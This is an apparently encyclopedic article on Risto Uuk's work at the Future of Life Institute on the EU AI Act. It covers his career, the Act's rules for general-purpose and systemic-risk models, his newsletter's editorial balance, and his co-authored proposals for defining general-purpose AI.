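# Risto Uuk's work on EU AI policy and research at the Future of Life Institute

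## Uuk's role and the law it concerns

Risto Uuk is Head of European Policy and Research at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technology. He works on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and especially on its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do a wide range of tasks. He also writes a newsletter on the Act and is working on a doctorate about the risks that the most capable of these models pose to society.

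The AI Act is the world's first comprehensive law on AI, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that develop general-purpose models. FLI hired Uuk while the law was still a draft. Since then he has argued for changes to the text, reported on it to a large readership and studied it as an academic. His work is therefore a convenient introduction to the subject, but his reporting and research are never entirely separate from his advocacy.

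How much he affected the law is harder to establish. In its staff biography, *Risto Uuk*, the Future of Life Institute says he "contributed to shaping" the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. The Institute is describing its own employee, and it names no article, amendment or negotiator in connection with the claim.

### Career

FLI began its European work in 2021 by hiring Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk. They described their roles in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread they ran on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2022. Brakel, a former diplomat at the Dutch embassy in Iraq, was Director of European Policy and led the advocacy with the EU institutions and in national capitals. Uuk was a Policy Researcher. Their roles must have overlapped somewhat in a team of two, and it was Uuk who told one questioner that the team had "engaged with" Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands,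 France and a few other countries.

Uuk was EU Research Lead by 2023 and later became Head of EU Policy and Research. He gave the latter as his current title in an October 2026 podcast interview with Jahangir, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), and said he had co-founded a laboratory for academic research on how to govern increasingly powerful AI.

Before FLI, Uuk did research for the European Commission on trustworthy AI and supported work on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists research on threats to humanity's survival. He also worked for the World Economic Forum on what a good economic future with AI might look like. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the economist Daniel Susskind took part in that project, according to the European Angel Summit's speaker biography, *Risto Uuk*. He has held fellowships from the Forethought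 Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which has its roots in effective altruism, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He has a bachelor's degree from Tallinn University and a master's in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics, neither of them in law or computer science.

Uuk's doctoral research at KU Leuven in Belgium concerns how to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. Its central term, "systemic risk", comes from the law that Uuk works on at FLI. In 2025 he was also a visiting researcher at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. That October, Uuk (2025) announced a book with the philosopher Lode Lauwaert, to be published by Wiley under the provisional title *The AI Safety Endgame*. FLI now lists it as forthcoming under the title *The AI Endgame*.

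FLI also describes Uuk as a member of the Estonian government's AI advisory board under the prime minister. This is probably the board of Eesti.ai, a national programme that Prime Minister Kristen Michal launched in January 2026, though the government has publicly named only some of the board's members and Uuk is not among them. The programme aims to use AI to double the value of Estonians' work by 2035, according to the Estonian government's *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs* (2026). Most of the Eesti.ai board's work is not about extreme risk, but some of it deals with control of AI. In June the board proposed official digital identities for AI agents, so that a person could, for example, let an agent prepare a payment without giving it access to everything else. The prime minister backed the idea, according to the Estonian government's *Estonia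 to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026).

### What FLI wanted in Europe

In the 2022 thread, Brakel and Uuk said FLI had two priorities in Europe. The first was to mitigate the risk, including the existential risk, of increasingly powerful AI, which FLI pursued mainly in Brussels by seeking a stronger AI Act. The second was to regulate lethal autonomous weapons. FLI sought support for a treaty on these mainly in national capitals, because the EU has little say over its members' defence. Brakel and Uuk said FLI chose to work on the Act because no major regulator had yet legislated on AI, and the first to do so might influence how others did.

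The wording of the first aim has since become milder. In the listing for the podcast edition of Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, FLI's European priority is to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence", with no mention of existential risk, although FLI still describes its general mission as reducing large-scale, extreme risks. The listing also includes FLI's number in the EU transparency register, a list of organisations that try to influence EU law.

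One participant in the thread asked whether it mattered that the EU was not an AI superpower. This is a serious concern for anyone choosing where to work, because if American and Chinese companies build the leading models, European rules may reach them late or not at all. Uuk called it an important argument but gave several reasons for working on EU policy anyway. He cited the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of foreign companies to adopt EU rules worldwide because the European market is too big to leave and one version of a product is cheaper than two. He also cited Europe's place in the supply chain for computer chips and the value of trying out regulation somewhere. He added that he and many other Europeans were much better placed to work on policy in Europe than in the United States or China.

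Uuk wrote that the field was so neglected that the EU still mattered a lot, "even if in absolute terms other regions were more important". This reasoning, typical of the forum where it appeared, focuses on the difference one more person would make, which is greater where few people are working. In his view, the biggest bottleneck was that very few people worked on these issues, and that little policy research looked far ahead while remaining practical enough to use.

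The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it rests on an impression of how many people were in the field, not a count. The thread also advertised a post for an EU policy analyst at FLI, and elsewhere on the forum Uuk invited readers persuaded by the case for EU work to apply. Uuk was writing ten months before the release of ChatGPT, and the neglect did not last after that, when general-purpose AI was hardly an obscure concern in Brussels or elsewhere. The Brussels Effect has held up better as a reason for EU work, since a law with fines gives foreign developers more cause to comply than a draft did.

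When asked how soon superintelligent AI might arrive, Uuk replied that such matters were mostly beyond what the team worked on, and pointed to a survey in which the median scientist expected general human-level intelligence in around 35 years. He believed that many European academics and policymakers gave too little thought to the longer term. But he doubted that this divided them from FLI in practice, because someone who worries about discrimination has reason to worry about general-purpose systems too. A bias in one underlying model can turn up in every product that other companies build on it.

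### How the Act works

Most of the AI Act classifies AI by what people use it for. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans uses at the highest level, of which there are currently nine, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. The second level covers high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Providers, the companies or bodies that develop these systems and put them on the market, must meet requirements such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The main duty at the third level is openness, so a chatbot's users must be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine. Most AI falls into the lowest level, which carries little or no new obligation.

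The scheme suits products with a specific purpose but not general-purpose models, since the same model may write poems, screen job applicants and look for security flaws in a bank's software. Legislators therefore gave these models their own chapter, which places duties on the provider regardless of how its customers use the model.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the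 model poses systemic risk.

"Systemic risk" has a legal meaning here with several parts, all of which must hold:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, that is, capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to public health, safety or security, to fundamental rights, or to society as a whole.
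- It can spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model and sell the result.

This standard is relative, since the level that counts as high-impact rises as the best models improve. The definition also doesn't list specific dangers. The Act's preamble gives examples, such as help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of human control, but which risks providers must examine, and how, still had to be decided after the law was finished. Much of Uuk's academic research addresses these questions.

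Capability is difficult to measure and to define in a statute, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would take eleven or twelve days to do that many. A provider whose model meets the threshold, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users, and may change the threshold.

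Developers can estimate the number of training operations before training starts, which makes it attractive as a threshold. But it doesn't measure what the trained model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss models that it would once have caught. The Act addresses this by letting officials designate models individually, though they have to notice those models first.

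The provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties: to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; to assess and mitigate the systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to secure the model against theft and attack. The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out these broad duties in more detail. The Code is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act or show this by other means. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

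The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the general-purpose rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require changes, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties applied from August 2025, but these powers did not take effect until August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Uuk told Jahangir that about three weeks after the powers took effect, the Commission sent companies requests for information about their safety practices. He cited a report by the news service MLex that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the recipients.

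### The Digital Omnibus and the timetable

In the summer of 2026 the EU changed parts of the Act that had not yet applied, through the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package to simplify EU digital law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and by a year for systems inside regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators said in the regulation that the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national bodies meant to oversee them were late, and that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

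Besides delaying the larger part of the Act, the Omnibus added the ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office stronger powers to investigate the AI systems it supervises directly, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. In these investigations, officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models, so the part of the Act closest to Uuk's work went ahead on schedule.

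The dates below are based on the amended law and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except for the first, which predates both.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
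| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban applies |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products apply (originally 2 August 2027) |

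## The EU AI Act Newsletter

*The EU AI Act Newsletter* probably reaches more people than anything else Uuk does. FLI publishes it free every two weeks under Uuk's byline. It summarises what officials have done about the Act and what other people have written about it. The 115th issue came out on 24 November 2026. The first probably appeared around March 2022, since FLI's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022) covers the two weeks to 12 December of that year.

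Each issue has two main parts. The first covers official steps, such as a vote in Parliament or a Commission consultation. The second, "Analyses", covers journalism, research, opinion pieces and open letters. Each item is a single paragraph, now about 150 words long, that names the author and links to the original. Some issues also list jobs. The first part still had the heading "Legislative Process" in September 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, but by October Uuk had changed it to "Developments". A narration service, Type III Audio, produces audio versions of the issues, which usually last eight or nine minutes.

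FLI reported that the newsletter had over 47,000 subscribers in September 2025 and over 50,000 in 2026, though the sign-up box on its website about the Act still gave an outdated figure of just over 40,000 in July 2026. A 2025 version of the box described the newsletter as "the go-to resource for EU policymakers", which may be true, but the subscriber counts don't show how many subscribers are policymakers.

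### From negotiation to enforcement

Issue 19 appeared just after the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the draft Act. The Council wanted to leave the rules for general-purpose AI systems to "implementing acts", detailed rules that the Commission writes after a law has passed. FLI considered this one of the most important points in the text, but the issue covered it in one sentence of a paragraph that also dealt with military exemptions, fines and much else.

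The analyses in the same issue called for different changes to the draft Act. Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted stricter rules for AI in migration and border control. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the draft would class smartphones and many other ordinary products as high-risk even where their AI had no safety function, and proposed edits to fix this. Speakers at an event on general-purpose AI held by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, argued that a law modelled on product safety did not fit such systems, and that legislators should place duties on whichever companies were best able to meet them. FLI was making much the same case to legislators at the time.

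Once the Act was final, the dispute moved to the Code of Practice and who would write it. The July 2024 issue, #56, opened with a letter from seven members of the European Parliament, from parties across the political spectrum, according to the podcast directory *Explore every episode of The EU AI Act Newsletter*. They feared that the Commission would at first involve only the companies that develop the models, which could then define the rules for themselves. They asked the AI Office to include civil society, which meant that FLI, as a civil society organization, stood to gain. In August, #59 covered a complaint from eleven technology industry associations, some of them representing Google and Meta, that six weeks in midsummer was too short for a consultation on the Code. The Commission extended the consultation.

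A year later, the argument was about whether the Act should go ahead on time. Uuk introduced #81, "Pause the AI Act?", in July 2025 with a Commission spokesperson's promise that there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". By December, the issue had 163 likes, while none of the next eleven had more than 24. The promise held for general-purpose models, and #83 announced in August that their providers' duties now applied. It did not hold for high-risk systems. In #90, in mid-November, Uuk told readers to expect the Digital Omnibus to propose delaying key parts of the Act by a year.

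*The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* came out on 1 June 2026, two months before the Commission's powers to enforce the general-purpose AI rules were due to take effect. It summarised answers from the AI Office, which said its main tool so far had been informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. The Office would continue these after August and use its formal powers where the dialogues proved insufficient. Uuk also included an article by Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, that set out these powers. Christoph argued that other governments and the companies themselves would judge the EU's seriousness by its early choices, such as how differently it treated companies that had signed the Code.

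### Issue 115, item by item

The three "Developments" in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) all come from Commission announcements. The first is about the Advisory Forum, through which companies and civil society advise on the Act. At its second meeting, on 16 November, the Forum elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and one from a Portuguese AI company to represent commercial ones. Its members also discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents.

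The second item covers a meeting two days later of the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. Governments exchanged information on topics such as banned practices, and the Board adopted rules for electing its chair to a two-year term. The third item covers a consultation on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments. From December 2027, some organisations will have to complete such an assessment before they start using a high-risk system. Uuk gives a deadline of 15 January 2027 for comments and an earlier one for organisations that want to test the template.

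These paragraphs are dry and contain hardly any opinion. The same information is on the Commission's website, but readers would have to know it was there and read three separate announcements. The newsletter is probably useful to a compliance officer or an official in a small ministry mainly because it saves them that work.

The analyses begin with a *Financial Times* report that supplied the issue's title, "Global Rules After the Midterms". EU officials hoped that Donald Trump's losses in the American midterm elections, along with voters' anger at technology companies, would make a global agreement on AI more likely. The report gives the views of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who thought that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time.

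The next item is an open letter to EU leaders from three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a former collaborator of Uuk's, also signed it. The signatories want the Commission to fully enforce the rules for the most advanced models, if necessary by fining providers or taking models off the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used. They also ask the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board, and argue that these measures would benefit European companies.

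The sixth item, from the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. In his account of the request, Uuk includes only the views of a Commission spokesperson.

Uuk adds almost no comment of his own, and he attributes the claim of a "seismic shift" in systemic risk to the letter's signatories. His influence comes from choosing what to include. All three analyses concern stronger enforcement or wider rules, and none of the six items presents the case against. The claim that strict enforcement would help European companies particularly needed a reply, because many in industry disagree. In February, Uuk himself had summarised the views of industry groups that welcomed the Digital Omnibus and wanted it to go further. Still, this is one issue, from a period when safety incidents dominated AI news, and other issues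 have a different balance.

### The website and the podcast

The newsletter has a companion website, which Uuk set up and FLI maintains. The site is older than the newsletter, and Uuk's post *The AI Act* (2021) went up there in August 2021. Its main feature is the AI Act Explorer, where people can browse and search the text article by article. The site also has a Compliance Checker, a questionnaire that companies can use to see which duties may apply to their AI system, and a timeline of when each part of the Act takes effect. FLI has added guides for small businesses, recruiters and others, and versions of the site in French, German and Spanish. According to the footer of *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), more than 60,000 professionals use the site's most popular resources every week. This figure also comes from FLI and counts website users, not newsletter subscribers.

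In 2025 the menu also included the pages "Why work at The AI Office?" and "Why join the EU Scientific Panel?", the latter about the group of independent experts that advises the Office. The newsletter has advertised vacancies at the Office too. This fits Uuk's concern in 2022 about the shortage of people in the field. The advertisements are useful to the AI Office, which has struggled to find enough technical staff, but they also mean that FLI is encouraging its readers to join an institution whose decisions it tries to influence.

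By October 2026 Uuk had renamed the publication *The EU AI Act: Newsletter & Podcast*. The podcast consists of interviews and is separate from the narrated issues. One guest was Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office. It is valuable to hear the person in charge of enforcement explain enforcement at length. But FLI was not an independent broadcaster, since it had its own views on how her Office should work and submitted them to the Commission in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

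### Neutrality

FLI lobbies on the Act, so its newsletter reports on a process in which FLI takes part. Readers can easily find this out, since each issue's introduction describes it as a newsletter "by the Future of Life Institute", and both the website and the podcast listing give FLI's number in the EU transparency register. But the introduction doesn't mention that FLI campaigns on the law, so a reader who doesn't know the organisation and subscribed to keep up with compliance deadlines may not take that into account.

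The website's address makes it easier to mistake the site for an official one. It is the law's name followed by ".eu". Many private organisations use that ending, but it looks official to anyone who doesn't know that the EU's own sites end in "europa.eu". The site is also "one of the top hits" in searches for the AI Act, according to Uuk's biography at Tech Policy Press, an online magazine. A notice at the foot of the page names FLI as the site's owner. For years the Commission had nothing as convenient, and it launched its own help desk and information platform for the Act only in October 2025. Uuk led issue #88 with them, although they compete with his own site.

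FLI's own views sometimes appear among the news. In May 2025 Uuk opened #78 with *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (2025), an opinion piece he had written for *Fortune* with the Estonian entrepreneur Sten Tamkivi. He named both authors, so readers could tell it wasn't neutral reporting, but few others who write about the Act can put their articles at the top of a newsletter with tens of thousands of subscribers. In #103, FLI's guide to the Act's transparency rules appeared, credited to FLI, under "Analyses" beside outsiders' work.

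The introductory line of *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*, from August 2025, is a less obvious case. It describes Trump's AI plan as "prioritising American supremacy over risks" and says the plan "won't protect US companies from global regulation". The line may summarise an article in the issue, but it cites no source, and readers would naturally take it as the newsletter's own judgement. Such lapses appear to be uncommon. Most introductions simply describe a consultation, a vote or a deadline.

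The best evidence of the newsletter's fairness is the space Uuk gives to critics of the Act. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from May 2025, he reported that Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who had helped draft the law, called the final version "vague" and "contradicting itself", and doubted that it could work without hampering innovation. Issue 112 included a *New York Times* article that said the Act had gone from a model for other countries to a cautionary tale. The *Times* found that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit. Most of the criticism in that issue, though, was that the EU was enforcing its rules too slowly or with too few staff, which is easy for FLI to publish. Uuk also prints objections that are harder for FLI, such as those in #19 and #77 that the Act asks too much of companies.

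Readers can check Uuk's summaries against the linked originals, but some of the links lead to the *Financial Times* or POLITICO's subscription service, so many people will have only his summary. He also passes on his sources' mistakes. Issue 77 repeated a Euronews figure of 22 Spanish authorities for the protection of fundamental rights under the Act. A reader commented that there were 12 and linked to the Spanish government's list.

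Outside endorsements of Uuk's newsletter are less informative than they look. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* recommends it, but like FLI, the Center is a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, and Uuk recommends its newsletter in return. He also recommends newsletters by his FLI colleague Mark Brakel and by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who does not share FLI's outlook and has argued publicly that AI does not pose an existential threat.

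## Defining and regulating general-purpose AI

The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended purpose and had no separate chapter for general-purpose AI. Large language models had no clear place in the draft because their developers mostly let customers choose the purpose. The draft's duties might have fallen on nobody, or on a small company that had built a product on a model but could not inspect the model's training data or fix its faults.

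FLI told the Commission about this gap in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, which Mark Brakel submitted in August 2021. Brakel used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an example. He expected later systems to be more general still, so FLI wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, not just a few stated purposes. According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, FLI also wanted the Act to cover harms that are negligible for each individual but serious for society, such as the micro-targeting of voters. It asked for whistleblower protection and a European AI Board that could amend the Act by itself.

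A commentator objected in *Brakel2021FLIPosition*, a set of reading notes on the paper, that the foreseeable misuses of general-purpose AI systems are endless, so no law could address them all. This is a good objection, because assessing every use of a general-purpose model is hardly more feasible than finding its one true purpose. Legislators eventually placed duties on the provider regardless of how the model is used.

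In summer 2021, general-purpose AI wasn't yet the main concern of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Eryk's (2021) account of FLI's work on the AI Act, in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, began with "subliminal manipulation", which FLI wanted the law to define broadly enough to include addictive advertising technology. *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), which FLI published the following March, put general-purpose systems first, and in May FLI published a whole paper on them. According to Open Future's summary, *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), the paper argued that software spreads to new areas faster than the EU can pass laws, so the Act should cover these systems by default and make their creators share responsibility with the European companies that use them.

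Uuk made a similar argument in the press in June 2022, nearly six months before the release of ChatGPT. By then the Council had added an article on general-purpose AI to its draft. Shrishak and Uuk (2022) argued in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that the new text still failed to address the harms.

### A definition based on tasks

The Council's draft defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising images, detecting patterns, answering questions or translating. In *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022) argued that this definition did not separate general-purpose systems from those with a fixed purpose. Uuk was one of the paper's five authors, four of whom worked at FLI, but Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez led the project and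 did most of the writing.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of generality. A system may have many abilities, such as processing both text and images, serve many domains, such as health and education, carry out many tasks, or produce many kinds of output. An image classifier can be useful in hospitals, factories and farms while doing the same task in each. It is general in its domains but narrow in its tasks, though the Council's wording could still cover it.

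The authors defined a general-purpose system as one that can do "a range of distinct tasks", either as it stands or after people adapt it, including some that its developer did not deliberately train it to do. GPT-3 qualifies because OpenAI trained it to predict the next word and people then used it to translate and write code. A voice assistant assembled from separate single-task programs doesn't qualify, however many things it can do. In *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, an article on the OECD's website, they added that defining systems by tasks should make classification easier because machine learning researchers already use tasks as a standard unit.

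In a follow-up paper, *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) noted that the Council's broad wording might even include linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a line to data. They didn't explain why, but regression does detect patterns, and people use it in almost every field. They also cited a survey in which 45 per cent of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft and 13 per cent weren't sure.

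Some supporters of strict rules disagreed that the Council's definition was too broad. In 2023 more than 50 experts and organisations signed a policy brief that called it "a good model", according to Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. They feared that a definition written around chatbots would miss later kinds of AI. A broad definition burdens makers of simple software, but large developers could argue that a narrow one doesn't cover them. FLI's authors worried more about the burden than these signatories did, which is perhaps surprising given FLI's concern with extreme risks.

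Another weakness of the 2022 definition is that it depends on what a developer trained a system to do. A company that deliberately trains one model on thousands of tasks could argue that the definition does not cover the model because it intended all of them, even though the model would be as general as any other.

### Four tests for generality

A definition based on "distinct tasks" leaves open what counts as a distinct task, such as whether summarising a contract is different from summarising a novel. Uuk and colleagues considered four ways to decide whether a system is general-purpose: the number of tasks it can do, its performance on them, its adaptability to new ones, and the emergence of abilities that its developers did not plan. They judged each approach by whether it was practical (clear and not too burdensome), flexible enough to work for speech, vision and robotics as well as text,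 and future-proof.

Counting tasks is the simplest approach. The EU would draw up an official list of tasks and set a threshold. An earlier proposal by Nicolas Moës of The Future Society suggested about ten tasks. Possible starting points for the list included a database of 19,500 tasks that people do at work and BIG-bench, a collection of 213 tests for language models. But the total depends on how finely the list divides tasks. The database of work tasks treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate, so a system's count could rise without any new ability. Officials would have to keep adding new tasks, and a developer could stop just short of the threshold.

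Counting the tasks a system can do also ignores how well it does them. A rudimentary autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but badly. Measuring performance on each task avoids this problem, and the approach is flexible because researchers have benchmarks for many kinds of AI. It is less practical, because regulators would have to agree on a passing score for a large range of tasks. Some benchmarks also measure the wrong thing, and a developer might try to avoid scrutiny by misrepresenting what its system can do.

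To illustrate adaptability, the authors contrast a face-recognition system with AI Dungeon, a text-based fantasy game whose developer customised GPT-3 for role-playing. The face-recognition system is useless without a picture of a face, and its training limits which other objects it can recognise. AI Dungeon also had a single purpose, and under the 2021 draft a regulator would presumably have put it in the lowest risk level with other games. Yet players could type anything, and with the right prompts they got it to do other things GPT-3 could do, because the developer had narrowed the product's purpose but not the model's abilities.

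A regulator can roughly predict what could go wrong with the face-recognition system from its purpose, but can predict very little from the purpose of AI Dungeon, even though the face-recognition system may well be the more dangerous of the two. This is the paper's best argument for regulating the model as well as the product. However, adaptability is a hard line to draw as a test because it is a matter of degree, and engineers often retrain an image-recognition network to recognise something else. The authors distinguish such retraining from adaptation by a prompt or a few examples, and they concede that some systems without a fixed purpose can't adapt in the second way.

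Emergence is the hardest of the four to use. A model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) may fail at a task that a model of the same design with 100 billion can do. If new abilities appear as models grow, nobody can limit a system to a fixed list of tasks in advance. But regulators can't always tell beforehand which systems will develop new abilities, and most of the evidence in 2023 came from language models. Uuk and colleagues concluded that observed emergence is a good sign that a system is general-purpose, but that its absence is only weak evidence that a system isn't.

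They recommended that a system count as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four tests, but they also said the tests work best together, which is hard to reconcile with that rule. Requiring only one test also makes the category larger, although they had criticized the Council's category as too large already. They proposed no thresholds, so the paper is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong than as a method officials could apply.

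### What reached the law

Under Article 3(63) of the final Act, a general-purpose model must be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. The definition covers both the number of tasks and how well the model performs them, but the article doesn't explain what makes a task distinct. The Commission adopted a simpler rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk.

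The paper did not include training compute among its four tests and mentioned it only when discussing emergence. Compute is much more practical than any of the four, because a developer can calculate it without first agreeing on a list of tasks. But it is less future-proof because training methods improve, which also weakens the higher threshold. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has worked on ways to classify models by their capabilities and generality instead.

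FLI says that Uuk helped shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk, and the phrase "distinct tasks" may be evidence of his influence. Gutierrez and colleagues proposed the phrase in October 2022, and by mid-2023 Parliament had adopted a definition of general-purpose systems that resembled theirs. In July 2023, Brakel and Uuk (2023) told the negotiators in *FLI Position Paper* that the word "distinct" was crucial, and the final text includes it.

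The shared wording doesn't prove that FLI influenced the final text. Parliament's separate definition of "foundation models", large models that others build on, mentioned "a wide range of distinctive tasks" and resembles the final text at least as closely as FLI's definition does. Legislators may have taken the phrase from there, from FLI, or from the machine learning researchers who were using such language anyway. The final text left out the more unusual part of FLI's definition, about tasks the system was not specifically trained to do.

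There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that FLI helped put the subject on the agenda. It pointed out the gap three months before the Slovenian presidency of the Council first suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. But others raised it too. In his own history of the rules, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) credits FLI "and other stakeholders" with the early warning, and says ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". A negotiator's account, or an amendment traceable to one of FLI's papers, would be stronger evidence of FLI's influence than this sequence of events.

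FLI's requests of July 2023 had mixed results:

| What Brakel and Uuk asked for | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|
| Rules in the law itself, not in later implementing acts | Yes, with much of the detail left to the Code of Practice |
| No exemption for providers that merely tell customers to avoid high-risk uses | Yes |
| An independent EU body for AI | An AI Office, but inside the Commission |
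| Checks by providers on who their customers are and how they use the system | No |
| Approval by an accredited outside auditor before release | No |

The last two would probably have cost providers the most. Brakel and Uuk compared the customer checks to those that banks carry out, and wanted providers to restrict or withdraw access when they found a risk. They argued for outside audits on the grounds that companies should not judge the safety of products they profit from. If FLI did influence the Act, it was more successful in shaping who should have duties than how demanding those duties should be.

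### The argument over delay

By the summer of 2025 the law was settled, but more than 45 companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, wanted a two-year postponement, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). They called the rules unclear and said the Code of Practice, already two months late, went beyond the law. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that they wanted the time both to simplify the rules and to prepare to follow them.

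Some people outside these companies also thought a delay reasonable. Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, said a delay should be an option if the Code was not ready (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*). Even Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said that a pause was possible if guidance came too late (BetaNews, *EU urged to pause rollout of new AI rules*).

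Uuk argued against delaying the rules with Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act as an adviser to Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate it. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) pointed out that the duties were in the Act, not the Code, and that companies had known the starting date for about a year. Companies could comply without the Code, and fines were another year away. Only a few providers faced the strictest rules, and many of them had already published safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry practice. Caroli and Uuk argued that a delay would therefore penalise the companies that had prepared in good faith.

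Caroli and Uuk were right about the law, but they understated the Code's importance. The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify in detail how, so a company that wants to know what will satisfy the AI Office needs more than the Act. When Caroli and Uuk wrote that the Code was ready, participants in the drafting had seen an overview of the final text, but the Commission did not publish the text itself until hours after the article appeared. That left providers about three weeks to prepare. The year without fines is the better answer to the complaint about short notice, since it gave providers time to adjust. The article's charge that some industry messages were "propaganda" adds little.

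The rules for general-purpose models took effect on time. Industry had more success in seeking a delay to the high-risk rules, which the European Commission proposed to postpone after the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline.

### Criticism of the Act's design

Some critics argue that a delay could not help because the Act was badly designed. *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025), published in The Regulatory Review, argues that the original approach "collapsed" once language models cut across every sector, and that legislators then had to add a second layer of rules based on capability. Nick Clegg, a former president of global affairs at Meta who is now an investor, calls the result "a dog's dinner". He told a conference in September 2026 that legislators should have paused to ask whether they needed a different law, and that the one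 they made could put European companies at a disadvantage, according to Constantin's *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (2026).

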